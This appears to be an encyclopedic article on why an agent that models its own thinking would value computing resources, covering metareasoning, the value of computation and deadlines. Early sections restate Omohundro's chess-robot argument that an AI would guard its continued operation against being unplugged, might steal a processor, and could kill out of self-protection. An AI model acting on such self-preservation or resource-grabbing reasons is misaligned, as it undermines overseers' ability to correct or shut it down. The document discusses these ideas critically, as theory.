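# Why an agent that models its own thinking would value computing resources

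## Agents, goals and the time that thinking takes

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an *agent* is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The computation it does to choose is its *deliberation*, which uses *compute*, meaning processor time, memory and the machines that supply them. An agent that needs compute to choose well can have reasons to acquire more of it, protect what it has, or use it sparingly, even when its goal has nothing to do with computers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, including resources,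 because those means serve a wide range of goals. When the resource is compute for deliberation, both claims depend on how much deliberation is worth to the agent.

### The chess robot

The standard example, from Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot built to win as many chess games as it can against strong opponents. Winning is the robot's *final goal*, meaning what it pursues for its own sake. A *utility function* represents such a goal by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists now typically treat utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. A machine can therefore have a utility function without having feelings. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) counts any system as intelligent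 if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

The robot seldom knows for certain what a move will lead to, so it needs a way to rank moves by their possible outcomes. The standard measure is *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of a move's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that move.

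$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes and $U(o)$ is the utility of an outcome. Suppose a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the robot must choose between a quiet move that leads to a certain draw and a sharp move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses. The sharp move has an expected utility of 0.6 and the quiet one 0.5, so the robot plays the sharp move. If a draw counted 0.7, the robot would play the quiet move, although the outcomes would still rank in the same order. The choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A ranking of outcomes is not enough for an agent deciding whether to think longer, because it has to weigh an improvement in its decision against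 a loss of time.

The robot's utility function does not include processors, but a faster one can still be valuable to it. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games and would win 60 percent of them with its present processor and 65 percent with a faster one. The faster processor is then worth 50 extra wins, minus any wins the robot gives up to get it. This is *instrumental value*, the worth a thing has as a means to an agent's goals, whatever those goals are. According to Omohundro, the robot would also find instrumental value in computing power to run its algorithms, money for chess books and tutors, and its own continued operation, since it can't win games if it is unplugged.

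The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* contrasts the value a thing has "for its own sake" with extrinsic value. The robot values processors only extrinsically, so its interest in them disappears as soon as they stop helping. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and that an agent might prefer to have less intelligence if it takes a lot of storage or processing. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

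Omohundro's chess robot is a thought experiment. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which searches only through board positions, the robot has to be able to represent its own power cable and hardware and have some way to affect them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) disputes Omohundro's argument as an account of AI systems that already existed. How much an agent must know about itself before the argument applies to it is a separate and substantial question.

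### A world that stands still

Most formal work on agents leaves out the time it takes to choose an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent receives a state from its environment and selects an action using its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. Time in this loop is counted in actions, and none passes while the agent is choosing. An agent that deliberates for a century therefore acts at the same moment, and collects the same reward for the same action, as one that deliberates for a millisecond.

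Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this interaction turn-based because the environment stands still until the agent has chosen, and the agent then waits for its next observation. This suits chess and Go, where the pieces stay put while a player thinks, although a model of tournament play has to add the clock explicitly. It is a poor fit for driving, because traffic keeps moving while the agent chooses. According to Ramstedt and Pal, engineers who apply the framework to real-time problems either pause the simulator while the agent chooses or make sure that choosing takes negligible time.

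In the turn-based loop, the time an agent spends thinking does not affect its score. The agent therefore never has a reason to stop early, since another hour of search might find a better move. It also has no reason to want a faster processor, because a slow one eventually reaches the same move.

Most research on agents built from language models still assumes that the environment changes only when the agent acts, as Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) observe in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They built three simple video games that do not wait for the agent. Each game moves on at a fixed rate, and if the agent has not produced an action in time, the game applies a default one, such as carrying on in the same direction. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one after another. An agent that planned at length scored an average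 of 0.92 out of a possible 1 when the games were slow, but its score fell to 0.05 as the researchers cut the allowance from 32,000 tokens per game step to 4,000. In the game Snake, it worked out a sound plan for a position that no longer existed and ran into a wall. A second agent always cut its thinking short enough to answer in time. The pace hardly affected it, but its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

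An agent that always thinks for the same length of time will fail when the world changes too fast for it or the problem needs more thought. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, found that training greatly affects how well an agent handles this. They trained copies of one small language model on Frogger and Snake. The copy trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97 percent of its reward at the highest time pressure. Even at that pressure, copies trained against a running clock matched or beat a copy that acted without reasoning, so some thinking was still worth the time it took.

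Schneider and colleagues also note that a real-time environment becomes an ordinary turn-based one if it updates slowly enough. A turn-based environment is thus a limiting case in which the world is so slow, compared with the thinker, that nothing happens while it thinks. Faster hardware makes the world slower relative to the thinker by speeding up the thinker. This effect disappears when a simulation measures time in tokens, because a faster processor then produces the same number of tokens per game step. Outside the simulation, as Wen and colleagues explain, thinking time is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time each one takes. If a game moves every 40 seconds and a token takes a hundredth of a second, the agent gets 4,000 tokens of thought per move, or 8,000 on a machine twice as fast.

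### Agents outside the world and inside it

If the environment keeps changing while an agent thinks, thinking uses up time in which the agent could act, even when the computer running the agent is outside that environment. In Frogger, for example, the cars cannot damage the server that runs the language model, and nothing the frog does can make that server faster. Ramstedt and Pal proved that their version of real-time interaction, in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose an action, can be expressed in the turn-based framework by including the action chosen a step earlier in the current state.

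A *Cartesian model* places the agent outside its environment and connects the two only through observations and actions. The name comes from Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. Its actions respond to what it observes, but its policy is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite that policy. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

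*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) builds its account on a comparison between two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he doesn't need to think about himself, because he is improving his play and not the brain he plays with. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her, so she can examine and improve herself, but things can also go wrong inside her. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she acts on and her thinking is an event in that world.

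For an embedded agent, a processor is an object like any other. It takes time to work, it can overheat, lose power or come under someone else's control, and the agent or somebody else can replace it with a better one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents depend on their environment for resources and can be damaged by it, and that a damaged agent is less able to maximize its utility. The processor is also finite. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the agent as a small automaton running inside a larger computation and shows that the size of its internal state space puts an upper limit on its capacity. An agent with such a limit cannot think through everything.

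Omohundro's chess robot is embedded in this sense. Its chip is in a room with a roboticist and a wall socket, and the robot can order a better chip just as it can move a bishop. An agent in a Cartesian model can't do this unless the model includes its hardware in the environment. How much of the argument for valuing compute applies in Cartesian models depends on details like this.

There is no complete theory of embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant think it is unclear what it means for Emmy to choose the best action, since she only ever takes one and her choice is itself a fact about her environment. An agent can have reasons to value compute even though this problem is unsolved, as long as the quality of its decisions depends on the state of some hardware and some of its available actions affect that hardware or how long it runs.

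### Two uses of a processor

Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such an agent would need compute for two purposes. One is to produce the digits, which its goal calls for directly. The other is to think about its choices, such as whether to build machines or rent them and which algorithm to run.

One way to tell deliberation from production is to imagine that the agent has already made every decision it will ever make. Extra processors would still let it compute more digits of pi, but they wouldn't help it deliberate, because it would have nothing left to decide. The chess robot also uses computing in both ways, though less obviously. It deliberates when it searches for its next move. If it copies itself onto ten more machines to play ten more games at once, it mostly gains production, since it plays more games, each about as well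 as before.

Discussions of AI and resources often fail to distinguish between computing power used for production, such as calculating digits of pi, and computing power used for deliberation. Bostrom's list of things a superintelligence could do with more computing power, for example, includes both running itself faster and for longer and creating simulated lives. The value of additional compute changes differently for the two uses. For an agent whose goal is to calculate pi, a second machine can be worth about as much as the first. But when an agent is choosing among a fixed set of moves, a second machine can at most improve its choice from the move it would have picked anyway to the best one available. If the agent had already found the best move, the extra machine was worth nothing for that decision. Particular goals, such as calculating pi, directly explain an interest in compute for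 production. An interest in compute for deliberation needs more explanation, since it could arise for an agent with nearly any goal.

### Reasons and predictions

Saying that an agent *has a reason* to get a faster processor means that the processor would help with its goals. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent ought, all things considered, to get one, and much weaker than predicting that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* makes the same distinction between what an agent has reason to do and what it ought to do. The chess robot's 50 extra wins are a reason to take a processor from the next laboratory. If the theft would probably lead the roboticist to dismantle the robot, the robot has a much stronger reason not to take it.

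Omohundro moves between claiming that an agent has a reason to do something and claiming that it will do it. He calls the robot's tendencies "drives" and says that systems will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them", so other considerations could override them. Later he writes that the robot will become a killer out of self-protection. For that to happen, the robot would have to notice its reason to kill, have the means to act on it, and choose according to expected utility, and nothing else it cared about could outweigh that reason. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. He remarks that filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. He adds that even an agent that recognizes such reasons may be hard to predict, since it may find ways of acting on them that nobody has thought of.

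An embedded agent that deliberates can have three kinds of reasons concerning compute. It can have reason to think less, because the world changes while it thinks and another hour of thought may bring less benefit than the delay does harm. It can have reason to get more or faster compute, so that it can reach the same decision sooner or a better one in the time available. And it can have reason to protect the compute it already has from failure, interruption and theft, because its future decisions depend on it. An agent can have one of these reasons without the others. A robot with two seconds left on its chess clock should stop thinking and move, even if a better chip would be very valuable to it in the next game. A robot about to play its last game has little use for a chip that arrives tomorrow. The strength of each reason depends on how much one more step of thinking would improve the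 decision.

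## What one more step of thinking is worth, and when to stop

A chess player who has found a good move can play it or keep looking for a better one. Choosing between the two is *metareasoning*, which means deciding which computations to do and when to stop and act. In 1968, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program could control its search by estimating how much each piece of analysis would improve its choice of move. James Matheson independently reached the same idea that year by extending a theory of what information is worth to a decision maker (Hay, Russell and colleagues, *Selecting Computations*, 2012).

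Good also distinguished two standards of rationality, and *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) starts from that distinction. An agent with Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory however much time and computation the reasoning takes. An agent with Type II rationality takes that time and computation into account, so only this kind of agent can have a reason to stop thinking before it has finished.

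### The value of a computation

The *value of computation* is the expected utility of the action an agent will choose and take once a computation ends, minus the expected utility of the best action it could take now.

$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a EU(a,\, t+\tau \mid r)\Big] - \max_a EU(a,\, t)$$

Here $c$ is the computation, $t$ is the present time, $\tau$ is how long the computation takes and $r$ is its result. The agent does not know the result beforehand, so it averages over the results it thinks possible. If the value is positive, the agent does better by computing before it acts.

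The chess robot is choosing between the quiet move, a certain draw worth 0.5, and the sharp move, which has an expected score of 0.6. Suppose it can first search the sharp line to its end and learn whether it wins. Six times in ten the robot will find a win, play the sharp move and score 1, and the other four times it will find a loss, play the quiet move and score 0.5. Its expected score is therefore 0.8 if it searches first and 0.6 if it moves now, so the search is worth 0.2 points to the robot, minus whatever it loses by using the time.

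All of that 0.2 comes from the cases in which the search changes the robot's choice of move. If the sharp move led to either a win or a draw, no result of the search could make the quiet move better, and the search would be worth nothing, however much the robot learned from it. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, Liu (1999) gives two reasons to skip a computation: it can't change the action, or the time it takes outweighs the improvement.

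To compare the improvement with the cost, Russell and Wefald assumed that utility splits into two parts. One is the worth of the action itself, as if the agent had taken it without delay. The other is a cost that depends only on how long the agent thought, and is the same whichever action it then takes. Under this assumption the value of a computation is simply

$$VOC(c) = \Delta(c) - C(\tau)$$

where $\Delta(c)$ is the expected improvement in the choice of action and $C(\tau)$ is the cost of the time. The *cost of delay* is what an agent loses per unit of time because the world moves on while it thinks. Horvitz and colleagues use the same subtraction as a special case of a more general formula, and they let the cost include memory as well as time.

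The assumption is reasonable in timed chess, where ten seconds of thought takes ten seconds off the clock whichever move the player is considering. It is less reasonable for a driver deciding whether to turn at a junction, because a few seconds of thought can remove the option of turning but not the option of driving on. In such cases the agent has to go back to the first formula and work out what each action will be worth at the later time.

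### Can more thinking hurt?

When thinking uses no time or other resources, an agent should think for as long as it can. It can always ignore the result of a computation and do what it was going to do anyway, so the expected improvement in its decision is never below zero.

The guarantee holds only on average, according to the agent's own probabilities. A particular search can still mislead the robot, for instance by ending one move before a promising attack fails. If the robot's evaluation of positions is badly wrong, searching further may not help.

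In a turn-based loop, the environment waits, so the agent loses nothing by thinking. If it instead loses something of value every second it thinks, the total loss keeps growing, while the benefit of thinking is limited by how good the best available action is. So there must be a point after which more thinking leaves the agent worse off, even if every further step improves the decision.

### A worked example

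The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real system. An agent has to make a decision whose expected worth after $n$ steps of computation is

$$V(n) = 100\,(1 - e^{-n/10})$$

A curve like this, which gives the expected quality of a decision as a function of the computation used to make it, is called a *performance profile*. The decision is worth nothing if the agent acts without thinking, and it can never be worth more than 100. Each step of thinking closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to 100. The agent takes one step a second, and each second of delay subtracts 1 from the decision's value, so the net value after $t$ seconds is $V(t) - t$.

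| Seconds of thought | Worth of the decision | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 10 | 53.2 |
| 23 | 90.0 | 23 | 67.0 |
| 40 | 98.2 | 40 | 58.2 |
| 60 | 99.8 | 60 | 39.8 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

The decision's value rises at a rate of $10e^{-t/10}$ a second. The agent should stop when this rate has fallen to 1, the value lost per second of delay. Solving $10e^{-t/10} = 1$ gives $t = 10 \ln 10$, or about 23.0 seconds. The decision is then worth 90, and the net value is 67.0. An agent that thinks for 100 seconds reaches an almost perfect decision but is no better off than if it had acted immediately.

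If each second of delay reduces the net value by $k$, the best stopping time is $10 \ln(10/k)$ seconds. It falls to 16.1 seconds when $k$ is 2 and to 6.9 seconds when $k$ is 5. When $k$ is 10, the agent should act at once, because the first second of thought would improve the decision by only 9.5. These figures assume the agent does one step a second. A faster processor would change both the stopping time and the net value.

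*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) draws a curve of the same shape for a computer system in intensive care. The system must estimate the probability that a patient has some condition before it decides on a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the system runs, but the patient is short of breath while it runs. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a factor that shrinks with time, instead of subtracting a penalty for delay, and the product rose to a peak and then fell.

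He then compared this method with a rougher one that makes faster progress at first but less later. The slower method had the higher peak net value when delay did moderate harm, but the rough method did when the patient's condition became more urgent. The same reversal appears in the worked example if the agent also has a quick method with the profile $70(1 - e^{-n/2})$, whose decisions are worth at most 70. If each second of delay subtracts 1 from the value, the quick method's best net value is 60.9, against 67.0 for the original method. If each second subtracts 5, the quick method is better, at 40.5 against 15.3. If each second subtracts 10, the original method isn't worth starting, but the agent can still gain 24.9 by using the quick one for two and a half seconds.

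### Looking one step ahead

An agent could try to decide when to stop by checking, before each step, whether the step would improve the decision by more than the agent loses by taking it. This gives the right answer in the worked example, where the agent loses 1 for each step. The twenty-third step improves the decision by 1.05 and the twenty-fourth by 0.95, so the agent stops after 23 steps.

The rule works here because each step helps less than the one before it. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) notes that looking one step ahead is optimal when returns diminish in this way, but makes an agent think too little when they don't. According to Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, returns usually diminish over most of a performance profile but not all of it. Many algorithms begin with a setup phase that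 produces no improvement. A route-planning algorithm may also stop making progress by swapping two links, then start again when it switches to swapping three.

Suppose the agent in the worked example needs five seconds of setup before its decision begins to improve. The first second of thinking then only lowers the net value by 1, so an agent that looks just one step ahead acts at once, for a net value of 0. It should have thought for 28.0 seconds, which would have given a net value of 62.0.

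The rule can fail without any setup phase, because two computations may be able to change a decision only if both are done. For example, the chess robot might have a quiet move worth 0.6 and a sharp move to which the opponent has two dangerous replies. Each reply has an independent 50% chance of refuting the sharp move. The sharp move wins if neither reply refutes it and loses otherwise, so it is worth 0.25 before any analysis. Checking a reply reduces the final value by 0.02.

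Whatever the first check shows, the robot will still prefer the quiet move, because the sharp move is worth at most 0.5 with one reply unexamined. The first check alone is therefore worth minus 0.02, and a robot that looks only one step ahead doesn't make it. A robot that plans for both checks will find one time in four that the sharp move wins, and will then gain 0.4, which averages to 0.1. The checks subtract 0.03 on average, because the robot always makes the first but makes the second only half the time, when the first reply turns out to be harmless. Planning both is therefore worth 0.07. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager in the same position, who must decide whether to evacuate a city as a tornado approaches. One simulation of the storm may never convince her that the city is safe, but two or more could.

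Even so, looking one step ahead can be much better than not weighing computations at all. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the assumption behind the rule does not hold in general, but still used the rule in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method for two-player games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

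### Thinking as a sequence of choices

Hay and colleagues avoid the one-step error by treating deliberation as a decision problem in its own right. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence, in which each choice leads with certain probabilities to a new state and a reward. The state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent either picks another computation, at a cost of $c$, or stops and takes the action that now looks best. The value of a plan for thinking is then

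$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the agent ends up doing, $S_N$ is the state in which it stops and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of action $i$ given the results in that state. $N$ is uncertain because the agent can let each result determine what it does next. The robot's plan to check the second reply only if the first is harmless is a plan of this kind, with a value of 0.67, compared with 0.6 for playing the quiet move immediately.

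Hay and colleagues proved that the best plan uses, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. Perfect information about the sharp move in the earlier example was worth 0.2. If each step of search subtracted 0.01, the robot's best plan would take at most 20 steps on average.

The bound does not hold for every run. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely at the outset. The agent can simulate the uncertain option any number of times. After one simulated success and one failure, its probabilities are back where they started, so it has the same reason to run another simulation as it did at the outset. The computation it has already used makes no difference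 to that choice. An agent that follows the best plan can therefore, if unlucky, use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

In this model, an agent that follows the one-step rule may stop thinking too early, but it never continues when the best plan is to stop. And if the rule would have the agent stop in every state it could still reach, then stopping is optimal. Hay and colleagues used these two results to limit how long an agent should think about some choices. Suppose one option has a known success rate and the other's rate could be anything from zero to one, with every value equally likely. If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent should never run more than 22, whatever the results.

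The model also shows that the value of a computation depends on what else the agent could do. In another of their examples, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and a second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75. The agent can learn the exact worth of either by giving up 0.2. If it has no other good option, it should examine the first, because it would choose the second by default and would switch only if it learned that the first was worth 1.5. If it also has a safe option worth 1, it should examine the second, because it can take the safe option if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

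Programs that play Go had been choosing which moves to simulate with algorithms designed for bandit problems, in which a gambler picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model. A gambler pays for every pull of a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit algorithms therefore avoid unpromising moves more than they should. They also have no rule for stopping, because they assume that the gambler plays forever. Selection rules based on the value of computation did better than the standard bandit rule in single decisions and in Go.

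Finding the best way to divide computing time can itself take a great deal of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. They assume the company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing. With five hours, it can save 2.5 by dividing the time between the first two cities. With six hours, it can save 4, but only by spending all the time on the third. They proved that the general version of this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. An agent therefore also has to limit how long it thinks about its thinking. Horvitz and Breese (1990) took up this problem in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*.

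Callaway and colleagues addressed the difficulty by having a program learn from experience to estimate the value of computation with little computation. They assumed that more computation never lowers the expected quality of a decision. The benefit of continuing to think then lies between the gain from one more computation and the gain from perfect information, and the program learned how much weight to give each. In a test where it could perform up to 29 computations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur, it scored within 5.19 percent of the best possible plan. It beat the one-step rule by 6.78 to 35.8 percent at every penalty per computation for which the best plan used more than one computation.

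The one-step estimate was least reliable when the penalty for each computation was small. Once the penalty reached 0.1, against a reward of 1 for a correct prediction, the estimate accounted for all the variation in the true value. So an agent under severe time pressure loses little by looking only one step ahead, because it will rarely have time for a second step.

### Deadlines

A penalty that grows by the same amount every second is only one way for delay to matter. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes it from two kinds of deadline, using a simulated robot that finds its way around one floor of a university building. The robot may know in advance when it has to stop planning and move. Or some event may force it to start moving at a time it can't predict, such as a moment equally likely to fall anywhere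 within an interval. In the paper's model of an uncertain deadline, the robot then acts on its best plan so far. In other situations, such as an auction that closes without warning, an agent that hasn't yet acted gets nothing.

These differences greatly affect how long an agent should think. The table applies them to the worked example, with the same performance profile and one step a second. In the last three rows, delay matters only because of the deadline.

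| How delay matters | When the agent should stop | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 a second | After 23.0 seconds | 67.0 |
| Known deadline at 30 seconds | At the deadline | 95.0 |
| Deadline at any moment in the first 60 seconds, when the agent must act on its best decision so far | When the deadline arrives | 83.4 |
| Deadline at any moment in the first 60 seconds, after which acting is worth nothing | After 16.7 seconds | 58.6 |

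All three deadlines fall at 30 seconds on average. If the agent knows the deadline, it loses nothing by thinking until then. If the deadline is uncertain and only interrupts its thinking, the agent still has no reason to stop early, but it should keep a usable decision ready at every moment. Dean and colleagues chose planning methods for their robot that could return a plan whenever they were interrupted. If the agent loses everything by being late, it should stop after little more than half the average time available, because every further second raises the risk that its decision will be useless.

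These conditions are easy to combine in principle. An agent that loses 1 for each second it thinks, with a known deadline at 30 seconds, should stop after 23.0 seconds, as it would with no deadline. If the deadline is at 10 seconds, it should think until then. Hay and colleagues point out that their model can handle a deadline if the state also records how much time has passed.

Some agents can act and think at once. Dean and colleagues also modelled a robot with one module that carries out the current plan while another works on the next. At regular intervals the planning module sends over its latest plan and receives the robot's current position. Such a robot loses less by thinking because it doesn't have to stand still, although it may follow a poor plan in the meantime.

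### Protos and the cost of delay in medicine

Horvitz and his colleagues at Stanford applied the theory in Protos, a program for medical emergencies. Their 1989 paper gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator immediately and risks cardiac arrest without one. If her distress is mild, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. The program has to estimate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms, and the calculation takes time. Delay harms her only if she is in respiratory failure, so the expected harm of calculating for longer depends on the probability being calculated. Because the value of an action and the harm of delay can't be treated separately here, Protos estimates how much each outcome will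 be worth at each later moment.

Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) obtained those estimates in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* by asking a decision maker to imagine a treatment that would either cure the patient instantly or kill painlessly. They then asked what risk of death would make this gamble as good as ordinary treatment after a given delay. The increase in that risk from one moment to the next measures the harm of waiting, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Rutledge, who had medical expertise, supplied the judgements about emergency care.

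Protos calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that the patient has the condition, and the limits move closer together as it works. Treatment is the better choice if the probability is above a threshold. After each round of calculation, Protos estimates the value of one more round, treating every probability between the limits as equally likely. It stops when that value is zero or less. It also stops when both limits are on the same side of the threshold, because further calculation could not then change its recommendation.

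In one case the program had to choose between a dangerous ventilation therapy for a severe respiratory problem and minor treatment for a mild one. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous therapy. The researchers later ran the calculation to the end, and the full result supported the same choice. When they made delay less harmful, the program computed for 40 seconds, long enough to prove that its recommendation was right given the information it had.

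Another patient had very low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, which could have come from heart failure or from a loss of fluid. One treatment removes fluid from the body and the other adds it, and the wrong one could kill. Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treating heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which made the value of the correct treatment decay eight times as fast. This time Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had proved that the recommendation was right. At the faster rate, the correct treatment would keep about 79 percent of its original value after 30 seconds, but only about 40 percent after 115.

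In many cases Protos did best to act after completing only a small part of its analysis. So a slow method that produces rough answers early could be more valuable than a faster one that gives no answer until it has finished. But making delay more harmful did not always shorten the analysis. As treatment loses value with time, the threshold for giving it rises, and in some cases the rising threshold stayed between the limits as they narrowed. The right choice then remained unsettled, and Protos analyzed for longer than it would have under less time pressure.

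Protos looked only one step ahead, and Horvitz and Rutledge saw two ways this rule could fail. In some cases the estimated value of another step fell to zero and later became positive again, so the program could stop too early. In others each further step appeared worthwhile for several steps in a row, while the patient's expected outcome kept getting worse. Horvitz and Rutledge responded by adding a version of the calculation that looks two or more steps ahead. Hay and colleagues' proof that the one-step rule never favours too much thinking doesn't cover the second failure, because in their model each computation has a fixed cost and the actions keep their value while the agent thinks.

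## What the agent must know about its own thinking

The chess robot gave its sharp move a 60 percent chance of winning, and searching the line to its end was worth 0.2 points. The position and the rules of chess already determined whether the line would win, and the robot knew both. It was uncertain because it hadn't worked out what they implied, and without that uncertainty the search would have been worth nothing.

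To value the search, the robot also had to estimate what the search might find and how long it would take. These estimates belong to the robot's *self-model*, the part of an agent's picture of the world that describes its own computation and hardware.

### Logical omniscience

Standard decision theory cannot represent the robot's kind of uncertainty. An agent whose probabilities obey the usual axioms is certain of every logical truth, and therefore of everything that follows from what it knows. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named this *logical omniscience*. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a puzzle about it that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Expected utility theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit first, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow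 for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

An omniscient agent already knows the result $r$ in the formula for the value of computation. Its best action is the same before and after the computation, so the computation brings no improvement, only a loss from delay. Such an agent could still use a computer for production, but not for deliberation.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman's *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes an agent that must say whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 if it passes. If the agent chooses a program for one particular number, the best program just prints the right answer without testing anything. A real agent doesn't know which program that is, though an omniscient one would, and it may not know how long a proper test would take either. A program's running time on a given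 input is a mathematical fact, like whether the number is prime, so an agent can be uncertain about it in the same way.

Leaving out this uncertainty gives strange results. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives the example of a safe containing a secret number that is worth $1 million to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try about a million of the trillion possibilities. On the standard calculation, learning the first 20 digits is worth nothing, because they give no information about the secret number. But an agent that knows them has time to try every remaining combination, so its expected gain from trying rises from about $1 to $1 million. Halpern and colleagues note that a theory that takes computation into account can also explain why a more powerful computer is worth buying.

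### Probabilities for unfinished computations

Hintikka's solution was to let an agent treat some logically impossible situations as possible. Lipman builds on this idea, which he traces to Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage. An agent that hasn't tested whether a number is prime gives some probability to each answer, although one of them is impossible. Thinking then means finding the impossible cases and ruling them out.

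In Lipman's example, the agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, both options are worth $100 to it. If it could test the number before choosing, it would expect $150, so the test is worth $50 before subtracting its cost.

The value of such a test depends on what the agent expects it to show. In another version of the prime-number problem, Halpern and Pass set the payoff at 10 for a right answer and 1 for passing. If the agent believes someone picked the number at random from those below $2^{40}$, it will nearly always be right if it answers "not prime", so a reliable test adds little. If it thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, learning of a fast, reliable test is worth close to 9.

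I. J. Good recognized as early as 1950 that probability theory needed such an extension, according to Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016). He later called probabilities that change through thought alone "evolving" or "dynamic". *Logical Induction* treats an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements as market prices. It requires that no trading strategy a computer can generate in polynomial time can exploit those prices, and it gives an algorithm that meets this requirement.

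The algorithm can form beliefs about long computations and about itself. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) acknowledges that it doesn't decide what to think about or use its resources efficiently. Its good properties also appear only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task will need. An agent needs such an estimate to decide whether to think for another second.

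A larger computer can reduce logical uncertainty but cannot remove it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that there are more logical consequences than any computer can hold, so any beliefs about logic that a computer can calculate must leave something out.

### What a self-model contains

To find its best stopping time, the agent in the worked example had to know its speed (one step a second) and its performance profile (each step closed about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect decision). It also had to know how much it lost by delay, but that is a fact about the world outside it.

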